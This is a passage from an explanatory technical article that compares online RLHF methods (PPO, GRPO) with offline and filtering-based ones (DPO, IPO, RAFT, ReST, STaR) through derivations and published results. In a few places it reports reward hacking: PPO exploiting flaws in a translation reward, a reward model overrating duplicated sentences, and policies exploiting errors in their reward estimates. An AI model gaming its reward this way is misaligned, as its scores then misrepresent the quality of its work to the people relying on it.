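# Cases where offline and filtering-based methods matched online RLHF

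## Online, offline and filtering-based training defined

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to give the kind of answers people prefer. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example answers. Classical RLHF is a form of online training, meaning that the model writes new answers during training, a second model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In offline training, developers collect answers and judgements beforehand, and the model learns only from these. Filtering-based methods select the highest-scoring answers from a larger sample and fine-tune the model on them.

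Offline training is simpler than online training and takes less time and memory, because it doesn't generate text or keep a scoring model loaded during training. Controlled comparisons have mostly favoured online training, but there are exceptions in published experiments and in the recipes behind widely used models. Judging these exceptions requires distinguishing "offline", "off-policy" and "filtered", which describe different properties that often occur together.

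### Preference data and the RLHF objective

The starting point is preference data. Each example has a prompt $x$ and two answers to it, the preferred one $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected one $y_l$. In the standard pipeline, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the SFT model writes both answers and human labellers choose between them. Other sources are common. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists datasets in which language models both write and judge the answers, and others that infer preferences from votes on public forum posts.

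To turn choices into scores, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and by 2 about 88%. A reward model is a network trained to estimate $r$ by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs in the data. If a program can check an answer, such as the final number in a mathematics problem, that program, called a verifier, can replace the reward model.

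RLHF then looks for the policy, meaning the language model in training seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta$ over answers, that solves

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how much reward the policy must gain to offset a given amount of drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward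 answers.

The expectation in this objective is over $y \sim \pi_\theta$, the policy's own answers. Estimating it directly therefore requires samples from the current policy, and those samples no longer follow the policy's distribution once the policy changes.

### PPO and GRPO in outline

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in classical RLHF, optimises the objective in a loop. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and PPO subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the score, which makes the KL penalty part of the reward. Another network, the value model, predicts the reward to expect from each point in an answer. The advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, of the token at position $t$ (a token is a word or piece of a word) is the reward received minus the reward predicted. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with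 a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

A noisy estimate can provoke a ruinously large step. The remedy in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) was to clip the update. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

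With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing once a good token's probability is 20% higher than when the policy sampled it. The ratio also lets PPO take several steps on one batch before sampling again, so it can train on slightly stale data, but *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that in practice developers stop after several updates and sample again.

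*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model. The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, which many implementations also divide by the group's standard deviation. If a verifier marks two of four answers correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the average is 0.5, so the update raises the probability of the two correct answers and lowers that of the two wrong ones with equal weight. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO otherwise resembles PPO. The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the same clipped term but subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence in the loss, whereas PPO includes it in the reward. Because GRPO judges each answer only against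 others in its group, it usually needs many more samples per prompt than PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

### DPO: the same objective without sampling

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the observation that the RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper. Take one prompt, divide the objective by $-\beta$, and the maximisation becomes a minimisation:

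$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution that reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right)$$

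Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the odds of giving the first answer over the second by $e$, about 2.7, relative to the reference model.

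Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains expresses the chance of a human preference through the policy alone. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fitting it to the data by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

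$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the reward. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, weighted by how badly the policy currently orders the pair. Every pair's weight starts at one half, when the policy and reference model are identical, and shrinks as the policy learns to order the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

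DPO needs no separate reward model or value model, and it generates no text during training. Rafailov and colleagues compared it with PPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using GPT-4 as the judge. With each method at its best sampling temperature, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. Results like this made it reasonable to ask whether online training was worth the extra models and computation.

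The derivation shows that the two methods share an optimum if the policy is flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$ and the preferences cover the possible answers. But real datasets contain only two of the vast number of possible answers to each prompt, and the loss is computed only on those two. Lanchantin and colleagues also point out that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

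### Who wrote the answers, how often, and what happens to the bad ones

Much of the confusion over "offline" methods goes away if one asks three separate things about a training run.

One distinction is where the training answers come from. Data are on-policy when the model being trained generated them, and off-policy when they come from people, other models or a much earlier version of the same model. The DPO loss works with either. In principle, its pairs come from the reference model, but developers like to reuse public datasets, as Rafailov and colleagues did. Their Reddit pairs came from a different SFT model with similar training, and their dialogue pairs came from a large unidentified model. To reduce the mismatch in the dialogue case, they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred answers and used the result as the reference model.

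Methods also differ in how often they draw new answers during training and in whether rejected answers enter the loss. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) samples several answers per prompt, discards all but the best or the correct ones, and applies ordinary SFT to those it keeps. DPO explicitly lowers the probability of rejected answers, and PPO and GRPO also do so by different means. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes GRPO's update as lowering the probability of any answer with a negative advantage, that is, one scoring below its group's average.

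| Method | Who wrote the training answers | Resampling | Do rejected answers enter the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | None | No |
| One-round RFT | Usually the starting model | Once, before training | No |
| RAFT (iterated RFT) | The current policy | Every round | No |
| Offline DPO | The reference model, or any other model or person | None during training | Yes |
| Iterative DPO | The policy from the end of the previous round | Every round | Yes |
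| PPO | The current policy | Every batch, or every few updates | Yes, if they score below the value model's expectation |
| GRPO | The current policy | Every batch, or every few updates | Yes, if they score below the group average |

RAFT is the method people most often misclassify. In *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the current model writes $K$ answers to each prompt in a batch and the reward model ranks them. RAFT then fine-tunes the model on the top answer to each prompt, uses the updated model to answer the next batch, and repeats until the reward stops rising. Within a round, this looks just like SFT. It also needs less memory than PPO because the steps are separate, so a machine need only load one model at a time, while PPO typically holds four (policy, reference model, value model and reward model). But the training data changes from round to round, because each new set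 of answers comes from the improved model.

Dong and colleagues say they train on online samples from the model itself, as reinforcement learning does. They built the loop because SFT on a predetermined dataset usually does worse than PPO. They attribute this to limited coverage, since a fixed dataset could match the best policy only if it included whatever that policy might produce. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, accordingly classify RAFT and its relative ReST as online methods, in a subgroup they call "SFT-like".

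If RAFT matches PPO on a task, the result is evidence about the last column of the table. It suggests that the policy could be trained on that task without rejected answers, and perhaps without a value model and clipping. It doesn't suggest that a fixed dataset would have been enough, because RAFT never used one. Testing that would require keeping the loss constant and varying the resampling.

Lanchantin and colleagues ran such a test with DPO. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. Training is fully online at $s = 1$ and offline when $s$ is infinite, in which case the starting model generates all the answers before training begins. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, the starting model scored 47.4%, offline DPO 53.7%, DPO with a refresh every 100 updates 58.9%, fully online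 DPO 58.7% and GRPO 58.1%, with standard errors between 1.2 and 1.6 points. They tested open-ended instructions on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. Offline DPO won 53.2% of these comparisons, DPO with a refresh every ten updates 81.6%, and fully online DPO 83.1%.

Occasionally refreshing the pairs recovered nearly everything that offline training lost. However, on the instruction task, refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable to use with the settings tested, and the experiment used only one starting model. Whether a recipe that uses the DPO loss counts as offline depends on how many times its developers regenerated the pairs.

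### The result that the parity cases go against

The comparison to beat comes from Google DeepMind. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, also held the loss constant, so that neither PPO's value model nor its clipping could account for a difference. They chose IPO, a close relative of DPO that minimises

$$\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right] - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

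DPO always gains something from a wider margin between the two answers. IPO aims at a fixed margin and penalises overshooting it.

The experiments used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and Chat Arena, which collects votes from people who compare chatbots side by side. A "golden" preference model of 11 billion parameters, trained on these datasets to stand in for human judgement, relabelled the pairs. The offline arm trained a policy of 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled pairs. The online arm used the same pairs to train a preference model of the same size, which then labelled new pairs generated by the policy during training. Both arms therefore relied on the same golden-model judgements. Online reinforcement learning usually gives access to the true reward, but here it gave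 access only to a model's estimate of it, which makes the outcome less obvious.

Tang and colleagues compared the performance of the online and offline arms at each level of KL divergence from the SFT model, a measure of how far a policy had drifted from it. They used the golden model to measure performance as a win rate against a strong fixed policy over 2,048 prompts. In both arms the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell, as the policies began to exploit errors in what they were optimising. At equal KL divergence the online arm was generally ahead, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was pronounced for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for Chat Arena and harmlessness.

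If anything, the tuning favoured offline training, which still did worse. The offline results pool runs across three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths, while the online results use one fixed setting, and adding runs to a pool can only raise its peak. One small reservation is that the fixed setting came partly from earlier work that tuned extensively on summarisation, where the difference was large. But the difference was also large on helpfulness, where nobody had done that tuning.

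To investigate why, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run had produced, shuffled them, and trained offline on the result. This dataset had the same coverage as the online run but mostly failed to help. Thorough shuffling hurt performance, although light shuffling did not. Training on high-quality pairs written by the final online policy barely improved the offline policy over its SFT starting point. Performance improved when the SFT model wrote at least one answer in each pair, which made the data close to on-policy at the start of training. Offline training also lowered the probability of the preferred answers in the dataset, more than online training did. A contrastive loss permits this because it only requires the probability of the rejected answers to fall further.

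Chat Arena was repeatedly an exception. On that dataset, the shuffled data brought offline IPO much closer to the online result, and with policies of 3 billion parameters, offline and online training performed about equally. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a "best-of-2" loss, which is SFT on the winner of each pair, the offline version matched the online one and did slightly better at high KL divergence. So the best-known evidence against offline training includes a case where it matched online training by using a filtering loss. Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the winning answers may be enough for that dataset.

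They acknowledge that their datasets are public and their setting is artificial, which may misrepresent how hard it is to model rewards in practice, and that none of their T5X models was close to the state of the art. The prompts came from the training split, so the experiment does not test generalisation to new ones. Scaling the policy up to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and offline training, but slowly. The comparison also did not control for compute, and online training used more of it. They did not conclude that offline algorithms must perform worse. They write that an offline algorithm with a repeatedly updated stream of data is "effectively an online algorithm", which fits what Lanchantin and colleagues later measured.

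### What a claim of parity has to state

Two methods are at parity when, on a stated metric and at a stated budget, they differ by no more than the noise in the comparison. A comparison can misjudge the difference or the noise, or use an unsuitable metric or budget.

Claims that two methods match within noise are the easiest to abuse, because an imprecise test can hide a real difference. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the offline and online DPO models of Lanchantin and colleagues scored 28.8% and 32.9%, with standard errors of 7.0 and 5.2 points, so the gap could easily be noise. On the much larger NuminaMath test set, the same models scored 36.4% and 39.6%, with standard errors of about half a point, and the offline model was clearly worse. Anyone claiming parity should therefore report how large a difference the test could have detected.

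An average over several skills can hide differences in the same way. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets and found PPO ahead by 0.7 points overall. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness, so comparing the methods on either skill alone would have shown a larger difference.

The budget can be measured in KL divergence, computing time, rollouts (complete answers sampled for training) or human judgements, and a tie when one of these is held equal can be a clear win when another is. If offline DPO matches an online method after equal numbers of updates, it has done so with less computation, because it generated no answers during training. A tie after equal computing time is a weaker result for DPO. Tuning effort also counts towards the budget. A PPO run with poor settings is easier to match, which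 may partly explain some of the early ties.

Finally, anyone claiming a match has to state where the answers came from for both methods. If a stronger model wrote the offline pairs, the offline policy had a teacher that the online policy lacked, so a tie between them doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. If the developers regenerated the pairs between rounds, they compared two online methods with different schedules.

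## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and self-training: RAFT, ReST and their relatives

RAFT belongs to a family of methods that repeat a cycle of sampling, scoring and SFT. Suppose a developer has 1,000 mathematics problems with known final answers. The model writes 32 answers to each, at a temperature (a setting for how random its word choices are) high enough for the answers to differ. A verifier checks all 32,000 answers, and the developer fine-tunes a model on the correct ones. That model writes the answers for the next round, and the cycle repeats until scores on held-out problems stop rising.

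If a reward model gives graded scores instead, the developer has to decide which answers to keep. Keeping the best answer to each prompt guarantees one example per prompt, even when every answer was poor. Keeping all answers above a threshold excludes the poor ones, but it can leave a hard prompt with no examples and an easy one with dozens. RAFT keeps the best answer, and Dong and colleagues note that ranking makes the method less sensitive to reward scale.

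### Which model writes the answers, and which weights training starts from

RAFT and ReST both use the latest model to write answers and then fine-tune that same model on them, although a developer could use two different models. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into two nested loops. In a Grow step, the latest policy writes many answers to each prompt, and these are added to the original human-written data. Several Improve steps then fine-tune the policy on the examples that score above a threshold, which rises with each step, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1. Each Improve step therefore uses fewer but better examples, and a lower learning rate to limit overfitting. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so ReST reuses the answers from one Grow step across several Improve steps.

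Other versions fine-tune the original pre-trained weights in every round and use the latest model only to generate solutions. The earliest is the Self-Taught Reasoner, introduced in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The model generates one worked solution per problem by greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token. If the final answer is wrong, the model is given the correct answer as a hint and generates a new solution, a step called rationalization. The original model is then fine-tuned on all the solutions that reached the correct answer, with the hints removed. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) dropped the hints and sampled many solutions per problem. Its method, ReST-EM, restarts from the original weights to stop the model from specialising too narrowly. In a comparison on coding, continuing from the latest weights did about as well as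 restarting on the task used for training, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a coding benchmark outside the training data.

"Rejection sampling fine-tuning" also refers to a specific one-round recipe by Yuan, Yuan and colleagues in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023). They sample 100 solutions to each problem from an SFT model, remove the wrong ones and keep one for each distinct list of equations. They then add the human-written solutions and fine-tune the pre-trained model on the result. Meta used a relative of these methods in Llama 2.

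| Method | Who writes the answers | What enters the training set | Where fine-tuning starts | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | The latest model, one greedy answer per problem | Correct answers, including those written with a hint | The original pre-trained model | Many |
| RFT of Yuan and colleagues | An SFT model, 100 answers per problem | Correct answers with distinct equations, plus human solutions | The original pre-trained model | One |
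| RAFT | The latest model, 8 to 32 answers per prompt | The best answer to each prompt | The latest model | About 10 to 18 |
| ReST | The latest model, 25 to 1,000 answers per prompt | Answers above a rising threshold, plus the original data | The latest model | One or two Grow steps |
| ReST-EM | The latest model, 32 or 64 answers per problem | Up to 10 correct answers per problem | The original pre-trained model | A few |

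ReST can be offline or online, depending on the number of Grow steps. With one Grow step, the starting policy generates every answer before fine-tuning begins, so training is offline. A second Grow step makes training online because the improved policy generates the new dataset.

### ReST-EM as expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues derive their method from expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting statistical models that contain unobserved variables. Let the reward $r(x,y)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy's success rate on a prompt is then

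$$S_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The aim is to maximise $\log S_\theta(x)$. The sum runs over every possible answer, so EM works with a lower bound. For any distribution $q$ over answers, Jensen's inequality (the log of an average is at least the average of the logs) gives

$$\log S_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log r(x,y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

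EM improves the bound in two alternating steps. The E-step holds the policy fixed at its current parameters $\theta_t$ and finds the best $q$. Since $\log 0$ is minus infinity, $q$ must give wrong answers no probability at all, and among the correct ones it should stay as close to the policy as possible. The solution is

$$q_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\,\pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}{S_{\theta_t}(x)}$$

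Sampling from the current policy and discarding wrong answers is exactly equivalent to sampling from the policy's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to one.

The M-step holds $q$ fixed and improves the policy. Only the KL term depends on $\theta$, and minimising it amounts to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_{t+1}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

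which is SFT on the correct answers. After the E-step the bound equals the current log success rate, and the M-step can only raise it. An exact round of EM therefore never lowers the average log success rate on the training prompts.

Actual training only approximates this, because samples are finite, optimisation is imperfect, and the guarantee doesn't extend to new problems. The ReST-EM loss also omits division by $S_{\theta_t}(x)$, so a problem the model solves 90% of the time would supply nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time. Singh and colleagues limit this imbalance by keeping at most ten solutions per problem. With 32 samples per problem, the easy one then supplies ten examples and the hard one about three.

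The derivation also covers graded rewards. If the chance that an answer counts as good is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, the E-step gives $q \propto \pi_{\theta_t}\exp(r/\beta)$. This has the same form as the optimal policy in the DPO derivation, with the current policy in place of the reference model.

### When filtering is the policy gradient

Online reinforcement learning follows the gradient of the expected reward. Because $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, this gradient is

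$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

With a 0/1 reward, wrong answers contribute nothing to the policy gradient, so the gradient is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the correct answers, multiplied by the success rate. If the developer samples answers from the current policy and keeps all the correct ones, one SFT step on them is therefore the same as one policy gradient step, apart from a constant factor in the step size. Zelikman and colleagues made this argument for STaR.

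But policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, which gives wrong answers a negative weight. This doesn't change the average gradient. The probabilities of all answers always add to one, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own answers, and so does $b$ times it. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes that such a shift leaves the optimum unchanged in REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. A baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy, but raising the probability of correct answers already lowers that of wrong ones. Filtering and the policy gradient should therefore perform similarly on fresh samples unless noise matters a great deal.

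This equality holds only for the first update after sampling. After that, the samples come from an older version of the model, and the exact gradient would weight each answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, as PPO does for tokens, whereas SFT weights them all equally. The average that was zero is also no longer zero, so including the rejected answers changes the direction of the update as well as the noise. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested a fix called RAFT++, which adds this ratio and PPO's clipping to RAFT.

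Training for several epochs on the same samples moves the policy further from the one that generated them. Dong and colleagues made two passes over each batch, and Gulcehre and colleagues ran 500,000 gradient steps in each Improve step. A round that long is much closer to EM's M-step, which fits the filtered distribution fully, than to a single gradient step. In STaR and ReST-EM, the samples in every round after the first are off-policy from the first update, because training restarts from weights that did not generate them. Greedy decoding and low temperatures also break the equality, since the samples no longer follow the policy's probabilities.

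Keeping only one correct answer per prompt changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt with success rate $S$, and the developer keeps one correct answer at random if there is any. The expected update is the policy gradient for that prompt multiplied by

$$\frac{1-(1-S)^n}{S}$$

With 32 answers, the factor is about 2 for a problem that the policy solves half the time and about 27 for one it solves 1% of the time. This rule gives hard problems more weight than the policy gradient does. With graded rewards, keeping the top answer means training on the best-of-n distribution, which has its own literature.

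### What the first papers compared

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred answers, trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model, and applied RAFT and PPO to the same SFT model. On 4,608 held-out prompts, the average reward was 0.772 for the SFT model, 2.077 for the main PPO run, and 2.294 for RAFT with 32 answers per prompt. RAFT also had slightly lower perplexity than PPO (4.03 against 4.16), meaning that it assigned slightly higher probability to the dataset's preferred answers.

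RAFT's margin over PPO depends on which PPO run it is compared with. A second PPO run with a weaker KL penalty reached a reward of 2.16, slightly above the 2.143 of RAFT with eight answers per prompt, though its perplexity was worse, at 4.47. Human evaluators compared RAFT with 32 answers per prompt against each PPO run on 100 prompts. They preferred RAFT to the first run by 66 to 14, with 20 ties, but to the second by only 44 to 32, a difference that could easily be chance.

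Dong and colleagues also put PPO at a disadvantage. Training the full model with PPO ran out of memory on their eight graphics cards, so they used LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights. RAFT updated the full model. They took most of PPO's settings from a public software library and searched over three KL weights and two learning rates. RAFT still finished in about 7 hours, compared with 8.7 for the fastest PPO configuration. RAFT was the better choice for a group with that hardware, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would match a well-tuned PPO that trains every weight.

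The ReST paper compared its method with PPO on German-to-English translation, using a small model and a learned metric as the reward. On a scale of 0 to 100, the supervised model scored 70.9 and PPO 71.6. ReST with one Grow step and four Improve steps scored 77.8 using 16 million distinct samples, fewer than PPO's 24 million. A second Grow step raised the score to 83.1, using 32 million. The run with one Grow step trained on a fixed dataset, so offline filtering beat an online method even without a second round of sampling.

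PPO was a weak baseline, though. It gained 0.7 points over the supervised model, less than the 1.0 gained by SFT on the unfiltered samples, even though PPO is designed to raise the reward. PPO's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, also fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's didn't change. Gulcehre and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of reward hacking, in which PPO exploited flaws in the reward. They gave the methods roughly the same amount of data but didn't match the number of gradient updates, and their human raters compared ReST with the supervised model but not with PPO.

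The other three methods had no online baseline. Singh and colleagues compared ReST-EM with SFT on human-written solutions, using Google's PaLM 2 models. They trained on 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. ReST-EM improved test accuracy on MATH by 5.9 points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger, and on APPS by 5.6 and 6.4 points. It also did substantially better than SFT on human solutions. ReST-EM had an advantage in that comparison because it used several solutions per problem, while the human data had only one. But training on the model's solutions still gave better results when both datasets had one solution to each of the same 5,000 or so MATH problems.

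Further rounds helped only on MATH, where most of the gain came from the first round. The larger model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. One round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so drawing new samples each round added about 1.6 points for the same total number of samples. This difference may be partly noise, since Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs, and another of their tests gave slightly worse results with 4,000 training problems than with 2,000. On APPS, accuracy on the training problems kept rising in the second round, but accuracy on the test problems and on HumanEval fell. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH.

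Zelikman and colleagues applied STaR to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The resulting model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions. GPT-J fine-tuned to give the answer directly scored 60.0%, and a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Yuan and colleagues used RFT to raise LLaMA-7B's score from 35.9% to 41.7% and LLaMA-13B's from 43.0% to 49.1%. These experiments show that models can improve by training on their own correct answers, but they did not test whether an online algorithm with the same verifier would have improved the models more. Xiong and colleagues later made that comparison and found that RAFT performed close to GRPO.

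### How filtering fails

Filtering can make a model's answers less varied. The E-step preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers, so one that was twice as likely as another remains so, and the loss of variety among them comes from the approximations. A rare correct answer may be missing from a finite sample, and therefore from the training data. Sampling at a low temperature also favors common answers, and this effect compounds over rounds. Suppose a model starts its solution in one of two valid ways, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.7, it uses the common one about 88% of the time. A model that learns these proportions and is also sampled at 0.7 uses it about 94% of the time.

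Yuan and colleagues found that RFT did not improve a 33-billion-parameter model whose correct solutions lacked variety (54.5% against 54.6% for SFT). The model produced 89 correct solutions per problem out of 100, but these contained fewer than three distinct lists of equations on average, compared with more than five for the smaller models. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT's entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability, fell quickly during training. They think this limits exploration and explains why GRPO overtakes RAFT after a slower start. Self-training does not always cause such harm. Singh and colleagues found that after ReST-EM, PaLM 2-L was more likely than before to solve a problem at least once in $K$ attempts, for every $K$ they tested, although the advantage was usually largest for a single attempt.

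Filtering also depends on the quality of the scores. In the ReST experiments, average reward kept rising with further Grow steps, but human ratings were best after one. The reward model sometimes scored a translation higher because a sentence appeared twice, and it became less reliable as the policy drifted. Of the losses that Gulcehre and colleagues tried in the Improve step, plain SFT earned the highest reward, but a more elaborate loss with a value function and a KL penalty did well with human raters. RAFT can include a KL penalty by subtracting it from each score before ranking. In Dong and colleagues' test, this reduced drift and lowered the final reward from 2.143 to 2.029 at the strongest setting.

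Verifiers have a similar weakness, because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. On a five-way multiple-choice question, a guess is right 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at higher temperatures produced more correct answers with bad reasoning and made the final models worse, so they preferred rationalization. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found instead that rationalization substantially increased false positives, so they chose temperature sampling. They used much stronger models, which may explain the disagreement. Selecting only for correct answers can also harm a model's calibration, the match between how sure it is and how often it is right. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), STaR often makes calibration much worse.

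Finally, the model learns nothing from a prompt with no accepted answer. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 72% chance that 32 samples contain no correct answer. STaR addresses this with rationalization, which on CommonsenseQA raised the share of training questions used from 70% to 87% and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K it recovered few problems, and accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. ReST can also leave prompts with no accepted answer when it applies one threshold to all of them. Gulcehre and colleagues tried keeping a top percentile of each prompt's answers instead, and got broadly similar results.

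*ReST-RL* (2025), a later hybrid, filters partial answers and has the policy continue the selected ones. It trains on these continuations with a version of GRPO and outperforms ordinary GRPO on several coding benchmarks. Because filtering is used here to choose the starting points for online training, the result supports combining the two but provides little evidence about whether filtering could replace online training.

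## Filtered fine-tuning against PPO and GRPO on problems with checkable answers

Comparisons on problems with checkable answers test filtering more cleanly than the early comparisons with PPO did. Every method can use the same verifier, so the results don't depend on how well each method works with a flawed reward model.

Xiong and colleagues found that an improved version of RAFT came within a point of GRPO on both models they trained, but in *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found that GRPO beat filtered fine-tuning by 8 to 11 points. In both studies, the filtered method trained the model on its own correct answers, but the studies differed in how often the model wrote new answers, how many problems it trained on, and how much each problem counted.

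### RAFT, PPO and GRPO on Numina-Math

Xiong and colleagues took prompts from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems with known answers, ranging from Chinese school exercises to olympiad questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller general model from Meta. In each iteration, the current policy generated four answers to each of 1,024 prompts, and RAFT kept all the correct ones.

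The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three test sets (Math500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench). Each model answered every test problem 16 times at a temperature of 1.0.

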